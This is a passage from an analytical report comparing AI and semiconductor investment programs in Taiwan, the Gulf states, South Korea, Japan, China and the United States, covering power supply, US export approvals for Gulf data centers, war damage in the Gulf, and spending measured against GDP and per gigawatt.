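Taiwan shut its last nuclear reactor, at the Maanshan plant in the south, in May 2025. The reactor had supplied only about 3% of the island's electricity, so its closure matters less than the growth in demand. In a referendum that August, about three-quarters of voters supported restarting Maanshan if regulators found it safe, but too few people voted for the result to count. In November 2025 the economics ministry accepted the state utility Taipower's assessment that a restart was technically feasible. Taipower expected safety inspections to take 18 months to two years, so on that schedule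 the plant could not restart before mid-2027.

The two Maanshan reactors could supply about 1.9 GW, less than a third of what South Korea's four southwestern fabs would need. A restart would help, but TSMC's expansion would still depend mainly on gas and renewable power. Gas generates close to half of Taiwan's electricity, and nearly all of the gas comes by ship. The law requires only about 11 days of gas stocks, which leaves the fabs vulnerable to a blockade.

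The power shortage also puts the government's two aims in conflict, because data centers for new AI industries need electricity that fabs could use. In 2024 Taipower stopped approving data centers larger than 5 megawatts in the north, where the grid is under the most strain.

### Land and workers

TSMC needs large sites with power, water and suppliers nearby, and Taiwan has few such sites. In 2023, TSMC dropped plans for a fab at Longtan, near Hsinchu, after residents objected to losing their land. Its expansion in Tainan and Kaohsiung avoids some of the competition for space in the north, and public spending on the southern cluster should help suppliers follow.

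Taiwan also has a shortage of workers, which more land will not solve. It has about 23 million people, and its population is aging and shrinking. The government aims to train or recruit 400,000 people in AI by 2028, but that figure counts places on courses and in recruitment programs, so one person can be counted more than once. New AI companies will also have to compete with TSMC for many of the same engineers, and few can match its pay.

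### What has to stay in Taiwan

The United States wants TSMC to make more of its chips in America. In 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, proposed that American fabs make half of the chips the country needs, and Taiwan rejected an even split. But TSMC now plans to invest $265 billion in Arizona and is considering sites in Texas.

TSMC expects its overseas fabs to reduce its gross margin by 3 to 4 percentage points in the next few years. That would be $5 billion to $7 billion a year, based on 2026 revenue. TSMC can afford this, but it would have less to invest in Taiwan.

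Taiwan's government can slow the move, because chip companies need its approval for large investments abroad. Between December 2020 and September 2026, it approved $44 billion of TSMC's American investment, according to Focus Taiwan's *Economics Ministry approves US$44B in TSMC U.S. investments since 2020* (2026). That is about 17% of the Arizona plan. Blocking the rest would be risky, since the United States could respond with higher tariffs.

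Taiwanese officials are more concerned about which technology leaves than how much money does. They have followed a rule called N-1, which requires TSMC's plants abroad to be at least one generation behind its best in Taiwan. In late 2025 they described a stricter rule, N-2, that would require a two-generation gap. A separate security law punishes people who pass key technologies, including processes for chips of 14 nanometers or less, to foreign powers.

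TSMC's timetable fits N-1 more easily than N-2. Its second Arizona fab should start making 3-nanometer chips in the third quarter of 2027, when Taiwan will be making 2-nanometer chips but not yet mass-producing the 1.4-nanometer generation. That gap satisfies N-2 only if officials count improved versions of a process as new generations. The second Kumamoto fab should meet N-2 more easily, because it is due to make 3-nanometer chips in 2028, the year TSMC begins mass-producing 1.4-nanometer chips in Taiwan.

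Neither rule limits how many chips TSMC makes abroad. If TSMC keeps building plants in the United States, Taiwan could keep the newest processes while its share of total output falls. American customers could then get more of their chips at home, but they would still need Taiwan for the most advanced ones.

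## The Gulf states: oil wealth, data centers and American chips

The United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia and Qatar are investing oil and gas income in data centers that run on American chips. The largest project, in the UAE, is planned to reach 5 GW. By 8 December 2026 builders had finished its first two buildings, which will provide 0.2 GW. None of the three countries makes advanced processors, so their plans depend on American export approval. The plans also depend on security. Iranian attacks damaged three Amazon data centers in the region in March.

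The three governments have no joint plan or budget. In March, DIGITIMES cited reports that Gulf states would invest more than $300 billion in data centers, chips and other AI infrastructure, about a third of South Korea's $880 billion. The projects companies have started or put out to tender are much smaller.

| Project | Capacity | Announced cost | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
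| Stargate UAE, Abu Dhabi | 1 GW | $30 billion | Buildings for the first 0.2 GW finished, equipment being prepared for use |
| Rest of the UAE–US AI Campus | 4 GW | None given | Likely to move to several sites |
| Humain's expansion with Nvidia, Saudi Arabia | 0.084 GW | None given | Installation planned from late 2026 into 2027 |
| Humain's Al-Saad data center, Riyadh | 0.1 GW, with an option for 0.2 GW | About $1 billion for construction | Out to tender since October |
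| Amazon's cloud region, Saudi Arabia | None given | $5.3 billion | Due to open in December |
| Qai and Brookfield, Qatar | None given | $20 billion | Partnership agreed |

### The United Arab Emirates

The AI company G42 leads the 5 GW project. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the national security adviser and a brother of the president, controls G42 and also chairs MGX, a state-backed company that invests in AI. OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank are partners in Stargate UAE, the project's first gigawatt.

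The $30 billion for that gigawatt is at the top of S&P Global's 2025 range. At that rate, all 5 GW would cost $150 billion, though the total would probably be higher now that memory prices have risen.

Khazna, G42's data center company, built the first two buildings. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports that they have entered commissioning, when engineers test the power, cooling and computers before customers use them. The two buildings account for 4% of the planned capacity. *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reports that Khazna is also about to deliver a separate 0.1 GW data center in Ajman, a smaller emirate.

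The rest of the project will probably differ from the original plan. In May 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) described a single 5 GW campus. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times based on six anonymous sources, reports that officials are now likely to build a network of data centers across the country instead. G42 replied that work was going as planned but that the details were under continuous review.

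### Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia's main sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund (PIF), set up the national AI company Humain in 2025. The state oil company Aramco has since taken a stake, which Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) puts at 49%.

In 2025 Saudi Arabia's Humain set a target of 1.9 gigawatts of data center capacity by 2030. Its latest projects are far smaller. In October 2026 it agreed with Nvidia to add up to 84 megawatts, including 50 for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) puts the deal at about 27,000 processors.

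Humain also asked for bids that month to build a 100-megawatt data center in Riyadh. MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026) estimates the contract at $1 billion, or $10 billion per gigawatt. That is close to Cleanview's figure for an empty American data center, so Humain will have to buy the processors separately. Even if the two October projects do not overlap, they total less than 0.2 GW, about a tenth of the 2030 target. A 0.5 GW data center that Humain and xAI announced in November 2025 would bring Humain much closer to that target.

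Humain also buys from Nvidia's rivals. *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco* (Combs, 2026) reported in August that the kingdom was adding capacity with those two American companies. Amazon is building its own data centers there, a $5.3 billion project due to open in December 2026, according to ServerNews' *Саудовскую Аравию превращают в крупный ИИ-хаб* (2026).

### Qatar

Qatar started later and has less capacity so far. Its national AI company, Qai, belongs to the Qatar Investment Authority, the country's sovereign wealth fund. Qai and the Canadian investment company Brookfield plan to invest $20 billion in AI infrastructure in Qatar, according to a Bloomberg story published in La República, *Brookfield abrirá una oficina en Doha para ampliar su fuerte presencia* (2026).

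Gulf Times' *Qai, MEEZA to deliver advanced AI infrastructure services* (2026) reported in October that Qai was installing AI processors with MEEZA, a Qatari data center operator. Technical Review Middle East's *Qatar's cloud and AI capacity grows with QAR 444mn MEEZA deal* describes a recent MEEZA sale of 3.6 megawatts of capacity for about $122 million. The first two buildings in Abu Dhabi will have about 55 times that capacity.

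### Where the money comes from

A sovereign wealth fund invests a state's savings, which in the Gulf come mostly from oil and gas. The fund buys shares and whole companies at home and abroad, and the state keeps the returns. So most of the Gulf money is public, unlike South Korea's, but the final cost to the state depends on whether the data centers make a profit.

Foreign cloud companies pay for part of the construction. Amazon has its Saudi project, and Microsoft said in November 2025 that its spending in the UAE would total $15.2 billion between 2023 and 2029. Foreign cloud companies may also buy most of the chips for the UAE campus. CEPA's *Mideast AI Bonanza Risks Undercutting US Chip Controls* quotes David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, saying that American cloud companies would own and operate "the vast majority" of its computing. In that case the UAE would mainly supply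 land, buildings and power and collect rent. Buildings and power connections make up about a third of a data center's cost, according to figures from S&P Global and Cleanview, so the UAE's share of a $150 billion project might be about $50 billion.

Debt is the third source. On 8 November, Humain signed two loans worth up to $667 million with Saudi Arabia's National Infrastructure Fund, known as Infra (Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026)). Infra is also state-owned, so the loans move public money from one Saudi institution to another. They would bring in outside capital only if Infra borrowed from private lenders.

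According to Nexithon Technologies, one loan of up to $293 million is for processors that use about 25 megawatts, and another of up to $373 million is for substations and power lines that could serve 1 gigawatt. The first loan works out at $11.7 billion per gigawatt, which is probably less than the processors will cost, so Humain will need to find the rest elsewhere. The second suggests that Humain expects power connections to become a bottleneck. It will have paid for 40 times the grid capacity that the first processors need, and the extra capacity will earn nothing until Humain uses it.

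### Gulf money in other countries

Some of the largest Gulf investments in AI are abroad. In return for American chips, the UAE agreed to invest in Stargate's data centers in the United States. Sacks described a provision under which the UAE would fund American AI infrastructure "at least as large and powerful" as its own. If both sides keep to that, the UAE will pay toward 5 GW in America as well as 5 GW at home.

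MGX is one of Stargate's original shareholders and also owns shares in OpenAI and xAI. In October 2025, MGX and other investors, including BlackRock and Nvidia, agreed to buy the American company Aligned Data Centers for about $40 billion. That is more than the announced cost of Stargate UAE, although most of a purchase price goes to the previous owners rather than to new construction.

Qatar's largest known data center investment is in England. Brookfield and Qai will invest £2.5 billion in a data center beside the Drax power station (Eastmoney's *布鲁克菲尔德与卡塔尔国家人工智能公司Qai将向Drax的数据中心投资25亿英镑* (2026)). Its planned capacity is more than 1 GW, according to MEED's *Qatar's Qai backs UK's Drax data centre project* (2026). If the £2.5 billion comes out of the $20 billion partnership, less will be left for projects in Qatar.

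Other totals combine domestic and foreign spending. AMD and Humain plan to invest up to $10 billion across Saudi Arabia and the United States (TradeArabia's *AMD, Saudi PIF unit to set up $10bn AI Infrastructure powerhouse* (2026)). The American government values its economic partnership with Qatar at $1.2 trillion or more and the UAE's investment in the United States at over $1 trillion, but those figures include aviation, metals and energy, so they are poor measures of AI spending.

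### What Washington has approved

Until late 2025 the United States blocked most large sales of AI processors to the Gulf because it feared the chips would end up in China. It has since approved sales to all three countries, on different terms.

| Date | Who can receive chips | Number | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | G42 and Humain | Up to 35,000 each | Security and reporting rules |
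| July 2026 | UAE government agencies | No number set | Excludes state-owned companies and contractors |
| July 2026 | G42 and its company Core42 | No number set | Approval expires on 6 April 2027 |
| July 2026 | Eight American companies in the UAE | No number set | Chips must stay with approved users |
| November 2026 | Qai | Up to 100,000 through 2028 | Control of physical and remote access, customer checks |
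| November 2026 | American-run data centers in Qatar | Up to 200,000 through 2028 | The same |

*US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* (Soliman, 2026) calls the 2025 sales part of a policy of "Compute Diplomacy". The sales were too small for the UAE campus. Humain's 84-megawatt plan implies 3.1 kilowatts per processor, and CEPA's estimate for the UAE campus implies 2 kilowatts. At those rates, 35,000 processors would use 70 to 110 megawatts, at most about half of what the first two Abu Dhabi buildings can supply.

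The July rule removed that limit for the UAE. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) lists eight American companies that no longer need licenses there: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. It also provides for favorable review of applications involving MGX. Other companies in the UAE still need a license, and G42 and Core42 must apply for new approval unless they become American companies by April 2027. G42 therefore has only a few months of certainty, although its campus will take years to build.

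Saudi Arabia did not get the same treatment. The UAE joined a group of NATO members and other close allies, and Gulf Times' *US makes it easier to export certain military items, AI chips* (2026), a Reuters story, notes that the UAE is the only member outside the international agreements on export controls. The 2025 approval for Saudi Arabia's Humain would cover the 27,000 processors in its new Nvidia plan if the company has not used the allowance for other projects.

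Qatar's approval, for 300,000 processors, is the largest that specifies a number of chips. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) values the chips at tens of billions of dollars. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the department's new term for AI. At 2 to 3.1 kilowatts each, the processors would need 0.6 to 0.9 GW, at least 160 times the capacity in MEEZA's contract. Qatar is therefore more likely to run short of data centers than of export approvals before 2028.

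An approval allows a sale, but the buyer still has to order the chips and Nvidia has to make them. Neither the U.S. government nor the Gulf companies appear to have published a total for deliveries. One of the few public counts came from Microsoft, which said in November 2025 that it had processors in the UAE equivalent to 21,500 Nvidia A100s, a 2020 model. Most of the approved chips are probably not yet in use, because the Abu Dhabi buildings are still being commissioned and Humain planned to start its Nvidia expansion only in late 2026.

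### Is the UAE rule a good deal for the United States?

The Commerce Department says the July rule is justified because the UAE helped during the war with Iran, invests heavily in the United States and has built its own system of trade controls. An American export control officer works in the country. The sales also align the UAE with the United States, since it agreed to cut its AI ties with China.

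Critics doubt that this is enough. Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy write in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) that it is unclear what the United States got in return. Senator Elizabeth Warren called for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about the security risks. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), a CNBC story reprinted by ChinaTechNews, also points to a possible conflict of interest, because MGX paid for a $2 billion investment with a digital currency issued by a company linked to President Trump's family.

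The security risk is that someone could ship the processors on to China, or that a Chinese company could rent them over the internet. Counting the machines in a data center can reveal missing processors but not remote use, so the Qatari deal also requires checks on remote access and customers' identities. In November the Commerce Department tightened its rules on overseas data centers generally. Operators must find out whether anyone in an embargoed country, such as China, owns or controls their customers, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). The department also added license requirements for five countries with a high risk of diversion, none of them in the Gulf.

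These controls give Washington lasting influence because data centers need new processors every few years, and a later administration could refuse to approve their export. The Gulf states could turn to Huawei, but it cannot make enough processors even for China.

### Income after oil, and influence

All three governments want income that will last when oil and gas sales decline. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, has presented AI services as a possible export for the UAE, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026). A country with cheap energy could sell computing to foreign customers over fiber lines. In Tom's Hardware's *The Middle East had everything data center builders and hyperscalers could wish*, Morgan Stanley analyst Mayank Maheshwari said the region was a prime candidate for data centers before the war because it had available power, capital, government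 backing and strong ties to Washington.

The plans depend on exports because the home market is small. The three countries together have about 50 million people, roughly as many as South Korea. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, says Stargate UAE's 1 GW will be enough to connect every government agency and business in the UAE to the most advanced AI models. Oracle is a partner in the project, which gives him a reason to praise it, but if he is right, the UAE would have to sell the other 4 GW abroad. American companies look like the main customers so far. One is to use 60% of Humain's new Nvidia capacity, and two-thirds of Qatar's chips are for American-run data centers.

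For the Gulf states, selling computing capacity to a few American companies is simpler than finding thousands of customers in Asia and Africa, and the companies' long contracts would make it easier to borrow. But much of the profit from AI services would go to the American companies, while the Gulf states earned rent. Their income would also still be volatile, since demand for AI computing could fall just as oil prices do.

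The Gulf governments also hope to gain political influence. In November 2026 the UAE, Qatar and Israel deepened their cooperation with Washington under an American-led AI pact aimed at China, according to Al-Monitor's *Middle East allies sign US AI pact* (2026). Data centers that American companies depend on could give the United States another reason to defend the Gulf. Many Taiwanese make a similar argument about their chip factories. But the Gulf's data centers are easier to replace than TSMC's fabs, because companies can build data centers in many other countries.

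### Heat, water and electricity

Summer temperatures in Abu Dhabi often pass 45°C, so operators there, unlike those in Inner Mongolia, can't cool servers with outside air for most of the year. They can use water instead, but the Gulf has little fresh water and makes much of its supply by removing salt from seawater, which takes energy. Cooling systems that recirculate the same liquid need far less water but generally use more electricity.

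This makes power the more serious limit. At full capacity, the UAE campus could use about a quarter as much electricity as the whole country uses now, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). That is about what the UAE gets from Barakah, its only nuclear plant, which took more than a decade to build. New gas and solar plants would be quicker to build, but solar power would need storage, and burning more gas would leave the UAE less to export.

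### What the 2026 war damaged

The United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, and Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In early March, Iran directly struck two Amazon data centers in the UAE. A drone strike near a third, in Bahrain, damaged it and disrupted its power, according to the Arab Gulf States Institute (AGSI), a research institute in Washington. Another strike damaged Amazon's operation in Bahrain in April, and falling debris slightly damaged an Oracle building in Dubai.

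The strikes disrupted banking and payments, according to *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI*, from the Washington research institute CSIS. Amazon's services in the region were still not back to normal in September. Cloud companies usually protect customers by keeping copies of their data in several nearby buildings, because a fire or power cut rarely affects two at once. That protection works poorly against an enemy that can hit several buildings in one attack.

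Stargate UAE is an obvious future target. In April Iran's armed forces threatened to attack it in a video that showed its supposed location. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and came under attack during the war.

The UAE is considering interceptors, electronic jamming, blast-resistant concrete and extra power and cooling systems. It may put some data centers underground and the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. Spreading the 5 GW over several sites would limit the damage from one attack, but each site would need its own power lines and defenses. Training large models would still require one large site. Reuters could not establish how much the changes would cost or how long they would delay the project.

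The war also cut the income that pays for the data centers. Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route out of the Gulf, and CSIS cites an estimate that Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Iraq and Kuwait together lost 6.7 million barrels a day of export capacity. Oil cost about $100 a barrel in late May, when the strait was still closed, according to The Next Web's *The Gulf was supposed to power the AI boom*. At that price the lost exports would have been worth $670 million a day, which adds up to the cost of Stargate UAE every 45 days. The countries can sell the oil later, but their funds had less to invest in the meantime. PIF had already cut back some of its large construction projects. Qatar had to stop producing liquefied natural gas, its main export, after strikes on the plants at Ras Laffan.

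### Did investors leave?

The Next Web reported in May that some companies were pausing investment decisions in the region. But the large projects survived. Brookfield confirmed its $20 billion Qatari partnership a week after the Amazon strikes, according to MEPEI's *Navigating AI in the Gulf*, and the UAE said its investment priorities had not changed. PIF's governor, Yasir al-Rumayyan, said, "We measure our returns not in quarters, but in decades." In May the business news service EnterpriseAM still counted more than $80 billion of regional data center projects with international backing.

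Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans*, argues that Iran tried and failed to make investors hesitate. Later events mostly support this. The first Abu Dhabi buildings are finished, and Humain and Qai both signed new agreements in the autumn. But state funds can accept risks that a private lender would refuse, so their continued investment is weak evidence that the region is safe. Orders from American cloud companies would be better evidence, particularly orders for the 4 GW of capacity that the UAE has not started building.

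Investors can also use Gulf money to build elsewhere. In March Semafor's *The risk-off sentiment in Gulf data centers may be overblown* (2026) reported that analysts expected the UAE to stay active in AI but perhaps to look abroad for sites, and that Europe could gain as businesses spread their data over more locations. Qai's investment at Drax, for example, gives Qatar a share of the profits from a data center far from Iranian missiles, but the jobs, the computing capacity and most of the political influence will be in Britain.

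## The six programs measured the same way

South Korea's $880 billion is the largest headline figure of the six, but the country ranks third by yearly spending, behind the United States and China. As a share of GDP, Taiwan and South Korea spend far more than the United States, Japan or China. The ranking by public money is less certain. South Korea's industry ministry argues for more support using figures that seem to mix three different kinds of total.

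### One table for six programs

| Program | Headline | Years | Yearly average | Yearly share of GDP | Public share | Planned data centers | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea: Three Mega Projects | $880 billion | At least 10 | $88 billion | 3.9% | About 4%, before tax credits | 8.4 GW, rising to 18.4 GW by 2035 | Company pledges, to be built in stages |
| United States: four largest spenders | $720–740 billion | 1 (2026) | $730 billion | 2.2% | | | Over $515 billion spent by the end of September |
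| China: computing network | $589 billion | 5 | $118 billion | 0.5% | | | Official estimate without a published plan |
| Japan: public support for chips and AI | $63 billion | 7 | $9 billion | 0.2% | 100% | | Cabinet framework, one-third funded by April 2026 |
| Taiwan: TSMC's capital spending | $60–64 billion | 1 (2026) | $62 billion | 6.1% | About 2% | | Company budget for the current year |
| Gulf states | Over $300 billion | | | | | 6.9 GW | Press total; buildings for 0.2 GW finished |

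An empty cell means no sound figure exists. The yearly average is the headline figure divided by the number of years, so South Korea's is $880 billion ÷ 10 = $88 billion, or 3.9% of its GDP of $2,246 billion.

The GDP figures are 2026 forecasts that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) published in October. Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026) lists $32.64 trillion for the United States and $21.55 trillion for China. 东方财富网's *IMF：日本GDP明年或被印度和英国超越 降至全球第六* (2026) gives $4.34 trillion for Japan, and 何's *IMF上調台灣今年成長率至10.7% AI需求推升經濟規模* (2026) gives about $1.02 trillion for Taiwan. The South Korean figure comes from 박's *韓 1인당 GDP 4만3천弗 사상 최초 전망…2028년 5만弗 돌파할 듯* (2026).

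The public share is government money as a percentage of the plan's yearly average, even where the headline figure excludes that money. South Korea's 2027 budget bill included about 6 trillion won for chips, power, water and industrial land, or 4.4% of the plan's average of 135 trillion won a year. A 10% tax credit on the southwestern fabs would add 8 trillion won a year and raise the share to about 10%. In Taiwan, the government's AI projects cost about $1 billion a year, compared with TSMC's $62 billion.

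The public share is blank for the United States, China and the Gulf. American states and the federal government give data centers tax breaks, but nobody publishes a total that corresponds to the four companies' spending. In China and the Gulf, state-controlled and private companies share the cost in unknown proportions.

The Gulf's $300 billion has no end date, so it has no yearly average. An older IMF forecast put the combined GDP of Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Qatar at about $2.2 trillion. Spending the money over five years would take about 2.7% of that GDP a year, more than the American figure. Over ten years, it would take 1.3%. These shares may be too low, because the war has hurt the region's economies. The IMF now expects Saudi GDP to shrink by 3.3% in 2026 (張, 2026, *IMF估台灣今年經濟成長超過10%！亞太第一、全球罕見雙位數成長*).

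### Is South Korea's plan 5% of GDP?

The whole $880 billion equals close to half of South Korea's 2024 economic output, which was about $1.9 trillion. The Next Web reported the share as roughly 5%, which is about what the plan would cost in each of ten years, so the article seems to have mistaken one year's share for the total.

The whole plan equals 39% of South Korea's 2026 GDP, as forecast by the IMF. The share is lower than for 2024 because the chip boom has made the economy larger. In November the IMF again raised its forecast for South Korea's growth in 2026, from 3.3% to 3.9%, citing record chip exports as a main reason, according to The Korea Times' *IMF raises Korea's 2026 growth forecast to 3.9% on chip boom* (2026).

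The result also depends on the exchange rate, and the won has strengthened since June. At about 1,330 won to the dollar, roughly the rate Wang used in November, the same 1,350 trillion won is worth a little over $1 trillion, or about 45% of GDP (4.5% a year). The IMF's GDP forecast presumably uses an average rate for the year, so the best estimate is between 3.9% and 4.5% a year.

The yearly share of GDP should fall as the economy grows. 박 reports that the IMF expects GDP to reach about $3 trillion in 2031, when $88 billion would be 2.9% of it. But the forecast and the companies' ability to pay both depend on chip sales. If memory prices fell sharply, GDP would grow more slowly and the plan would be a heavier burden just as Samsung and SK Hynix were earning less.

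Thairath's *South Korea Commits $1.2 Trillion to Build Chip Manufacturing Base* (2026) gives a larger total, which it puts at almost two-thirds of GDP. It apparently adds 800 trillion won for the fabs, 1,000 trillion for both phases of data centers and 30 trillion for research, for a total of 1,830 trillion won, or $1.19 trillion at June's rate. That would be 53% of GDP on the October forecast. This total is a reasonable measure of the longer program, but the second phase of data centers runs to 2035 and is less certain than the first.

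The American figure differs from the others because the companies are already spending the money. The four companies' $730 billion for 2026 is more than eight times the yearly average of South Korea's ten-year plan. But the American economy is about 14.5 times as large as South Korea's, so South Korea's plan is larger relative to its economy, if companies carry it out.

### Cost per gigawatt

The first phase of South Korea's data centers would cost 550 trillion won for 8.4 GW, or about $42.5 billion per gigawatt. Costs differ so much between projects mainly because some include processors and memory, while others cover only buildings and power.

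| Project | Cost per gigawatt | Processors and memory included? |
|---|---|---|
| Zhongwei, China (proposed) | $3.6 billion | Almost certainly not |
| Humain's Al-Saad data center, Saudi Arabia | $10 billion | No |
| Crusoe's data centers, United States | $19.2 billion | No, but gas power plants are |
| Stargate's Abilene site, Texas | $26 billion | Yes |
| Stargate UAE | $30 billion | Not stated, but probably |
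| South Korea, first phase | $42.5 billion | Not stated, but almost certainly |
| Stargate, United States, as announced | $50 billion | Probably |

South Korea's figure almost certainly includes chips. Otherwise, construction there would have to cost more than twice as much as Crusoe's, even though Crusoe also builds gas power plants.

Cleanview puts the typical cost of an empty American data center at about $10 billion per gigawatt. At that rate, the buildings and power connections for 8.4 GW would cost $84 billion. The other $273 billion, almost a third of the $880 billion plan, would go to processors, memory and other equipment.

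The plan's cost per gigawatt is 63% above Epoch AI's estimate for Abilene, but part of the gap may come from how each project counts power. Abilene's 1.2 GW includes cooling, while its computing equipment draws about 0.82 GW. The site cost about $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment. If South Korea's 8.4 GW counts only computing equipment, its data centers would cost only about 12% more per gigawatt than Abilene on the same basis. The rise in memory prices since builders equipped much of Abilene could easily explain that difference.

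Announced totals also tend to overstate the cost per gigawatt, as the gap between Stargate's $50 billion per gigawatt and Abilene's $26 billion suggests. South Korea's 550 trillion won is also an announced total, and the main construction at its sites has yet to begin. The three groups may spend less than that on 8.4 GW, or spend it all and build more.

The figure for Stargate UAE is lower partly because it predates the steepest increases in memory prices. It is better evidence of what the partners expected to pay than of what the equipment will cost. The Gulf's cheap electricity reduces the cost of running a data center but not the price of its processors.

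### The industry ministry's figures

In July, South Korea's industry ministry said that China was providing 152 trillion won in fiscal support for chips, Japan 85 trillion and the United States 80 trillion. Financial News reported these figures without saying what they count. The closest known totals suggest that the ministry's figures cover different kinds of support and different periods.

| Country | Ministry's figure | In dollars | Closest known total | Form of support |
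|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 152 trillion won | $99 billion | About 687 billion yuan ($101 billion) in three national chip funds since 2014 | Share purchases |
| Japan | 85 trillion won | $55 billion | 10 trillion yen ($63 billion) framework to fiscal 2030 | Grants, research contracts, shares and guarantees |
| United States | 80 trillion won | $52 billion | $52.7 billion in the CHIPS Act of 2022 | Mainly grants and research |

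The American figures match very closely, and small changes in the exchange rate could explain the difference between the Chinese figures. The Japanese figures match less well. The 10 trillion yen framework would be about 96 trillion won at June's rates, while the 7.2 trillion yen that Japan had budgeted for chips and AI between 2021 and April 2026 would be 69 trillion won. The ministry may have converted the framework at an older rate or left part of it out.

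If these matches are right, the figures are a poor guide to what each country's support costs. They compare Chinese share purchases with Japanese guarantees and American grants, which cost a state very different amounts. They also leave out the American chip tax credit. At its 35% rate, the credit would cost as much as the ministry's whole figure for the United States once companies spent $148 billion on qualifying fabs and machines.

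The programs also cover different periods. China's three funds raised an average of about $8 billion a year between 2014 and 2026. Japan's framework averages $9 billion a year, and the CHIPS Act about $10.5 billion if its money covers five years. On this annual basis, the three countries are almost level, and China drops from first to last. The funds are only one part of China's support for its chipmakers, so this does not mean that China subsidizes them less than the other two countries do.

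The industry minister, Kim Jung-kwan, had a reason to choose large totals. 박 reported that Kim presented them to the president at a meeting on government spending priorities, where he called for support that matched or exceeded rival countries'. A rival's total over many years makes South Korea's yearly chip budget look small, even if the figures are correct. For example, the 4.2 trillion won for chips in the 2027 budget bill is about 3% of the Chinese figure, but that compares one year of spending with 12 years of fundraising.

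South Korea's National Growth Fund is worth 150 trillion won, almost exactly the ministry's figure for China. In March the government allowed the fund to invest nearly unlimited amounts in large projects by companies such as Samsung and SK Hynix, according to 류 (2026), in *150조 국민성장펀드, D램 등 '메가 프로젝트' 한도 빗장 풀었다*. About half of the fund is to come from banks and private investors, and not all of it is for chips. The public half alone is 75 trillion won, slightly less than the ministry's figures for Japan and the United States.

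The industry ministry's budget for 2027 is 13.4 trillion won, 42.3% more than in 2026 and the largest since the ministry's creation in 2013, according to *산업부 내년 예산 13.4조 '역대 최대'…반도체·자원안보 강화* (박, 2026). The National Assembly kept the 2.6 trillion won special account for chips and the 1.5 trillion won for the southwestern cluster. The budget also includes 700 billion won ($450 million) in new subsidies for companies that make large investments outside the capital region. Part of the increase is unrelated to chips, since 1.4 trillion won compensates oil refiners for losses under a cap on fuel prices.

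### Public money in a single year

Yearly budgets allow a fairer comparison, though only three of the governments publish suitable figures.

| Country | Budget | Amount | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 2027 bill, Three Mega Projects and AI | $13.8 billion | 0.5% |
| Japan | Fiscal 2026, chips and AI | $7.8 billion | 0.2% |
| Taiwan | 2027, Ten New AI projects | $1.3 billion | 0.1% |

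The South Korean share uses the IMF's GDP forecast for 2027, and the Taiwanese share uses the one for 2026. By this measure, South Korea's government spends more than Japan's, both in dollars and as a share of GDP.

Japan may come closer in fiscal 2027, because METI has requested 2 trillion yen ($12.5 billion) for AI, chips and robots that year. Japan probably already spends more on chipmaking itself, because more than half of the South Korean budget is for AI models, processors and public services.

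### Removing double counting

Japan, South Korea and Taiwan have pledged $1.4 trillion for investment in the United States, including Taiwan's guarantees. That is more than one and a half times South Korea's domestic plan. Washington can claim much of this investment as its own, but the table's American row leaves it out because the money comes from other countries and much of it is for industries other than AI.

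The clearest overlap is in Taiwan's figures. TSMC's $62 billion budget covers its plants worldwide, including the Arizona fabs that also count toward Taiwan's pledge to the United States and the Japanese plants that METI subsidizes. The $42 billion to $45 billion that would be left for Taiwan is 4.1% to 4.4% of its GDP, compared with 6.1% for the whole budget.

South Korea's $880 billion does not include its pledge to invest in the United States. The cash part of that pledge, up to $20 billion a year, would be additional. But American pressure on Samsung and SK Hynix to build more plants in the United States is growing, according to *美 압박 속 中 따라붙어… K반도체 정부·기업 '원팀' 대응을* (박 and 김, 2026). If either company met that demand with money it had promised to spend in Gwangju, both governments could count the same money.

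Memory sales create another overlap within the South Korean plan, because Samsung and SK Hynix could spend what they earn from the data centers on the fabs. If 47% of the data center money went to memory, the share TrendForce forecast for the large cloud companies in 2026, and the two companies supplied two-thirds of that memory, they would receive about 172 trillion won ($112 billion). The plan would then need only $768 billion from other sources, or 3.4% of GDP a year. The $112 billion is an upper limit on the overlap, since the companies must first pay to make the chips. South Korea would still get both the data centers and the fabs, but companies would have to find less money to build them.

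Leaving out projects that companies may have planned before June makes a bigger difference. Only the four southwestern fabs are clearly new. They would cost $519 billion, or $52 billion a year (2.3% of GDP) if construction took ten years.

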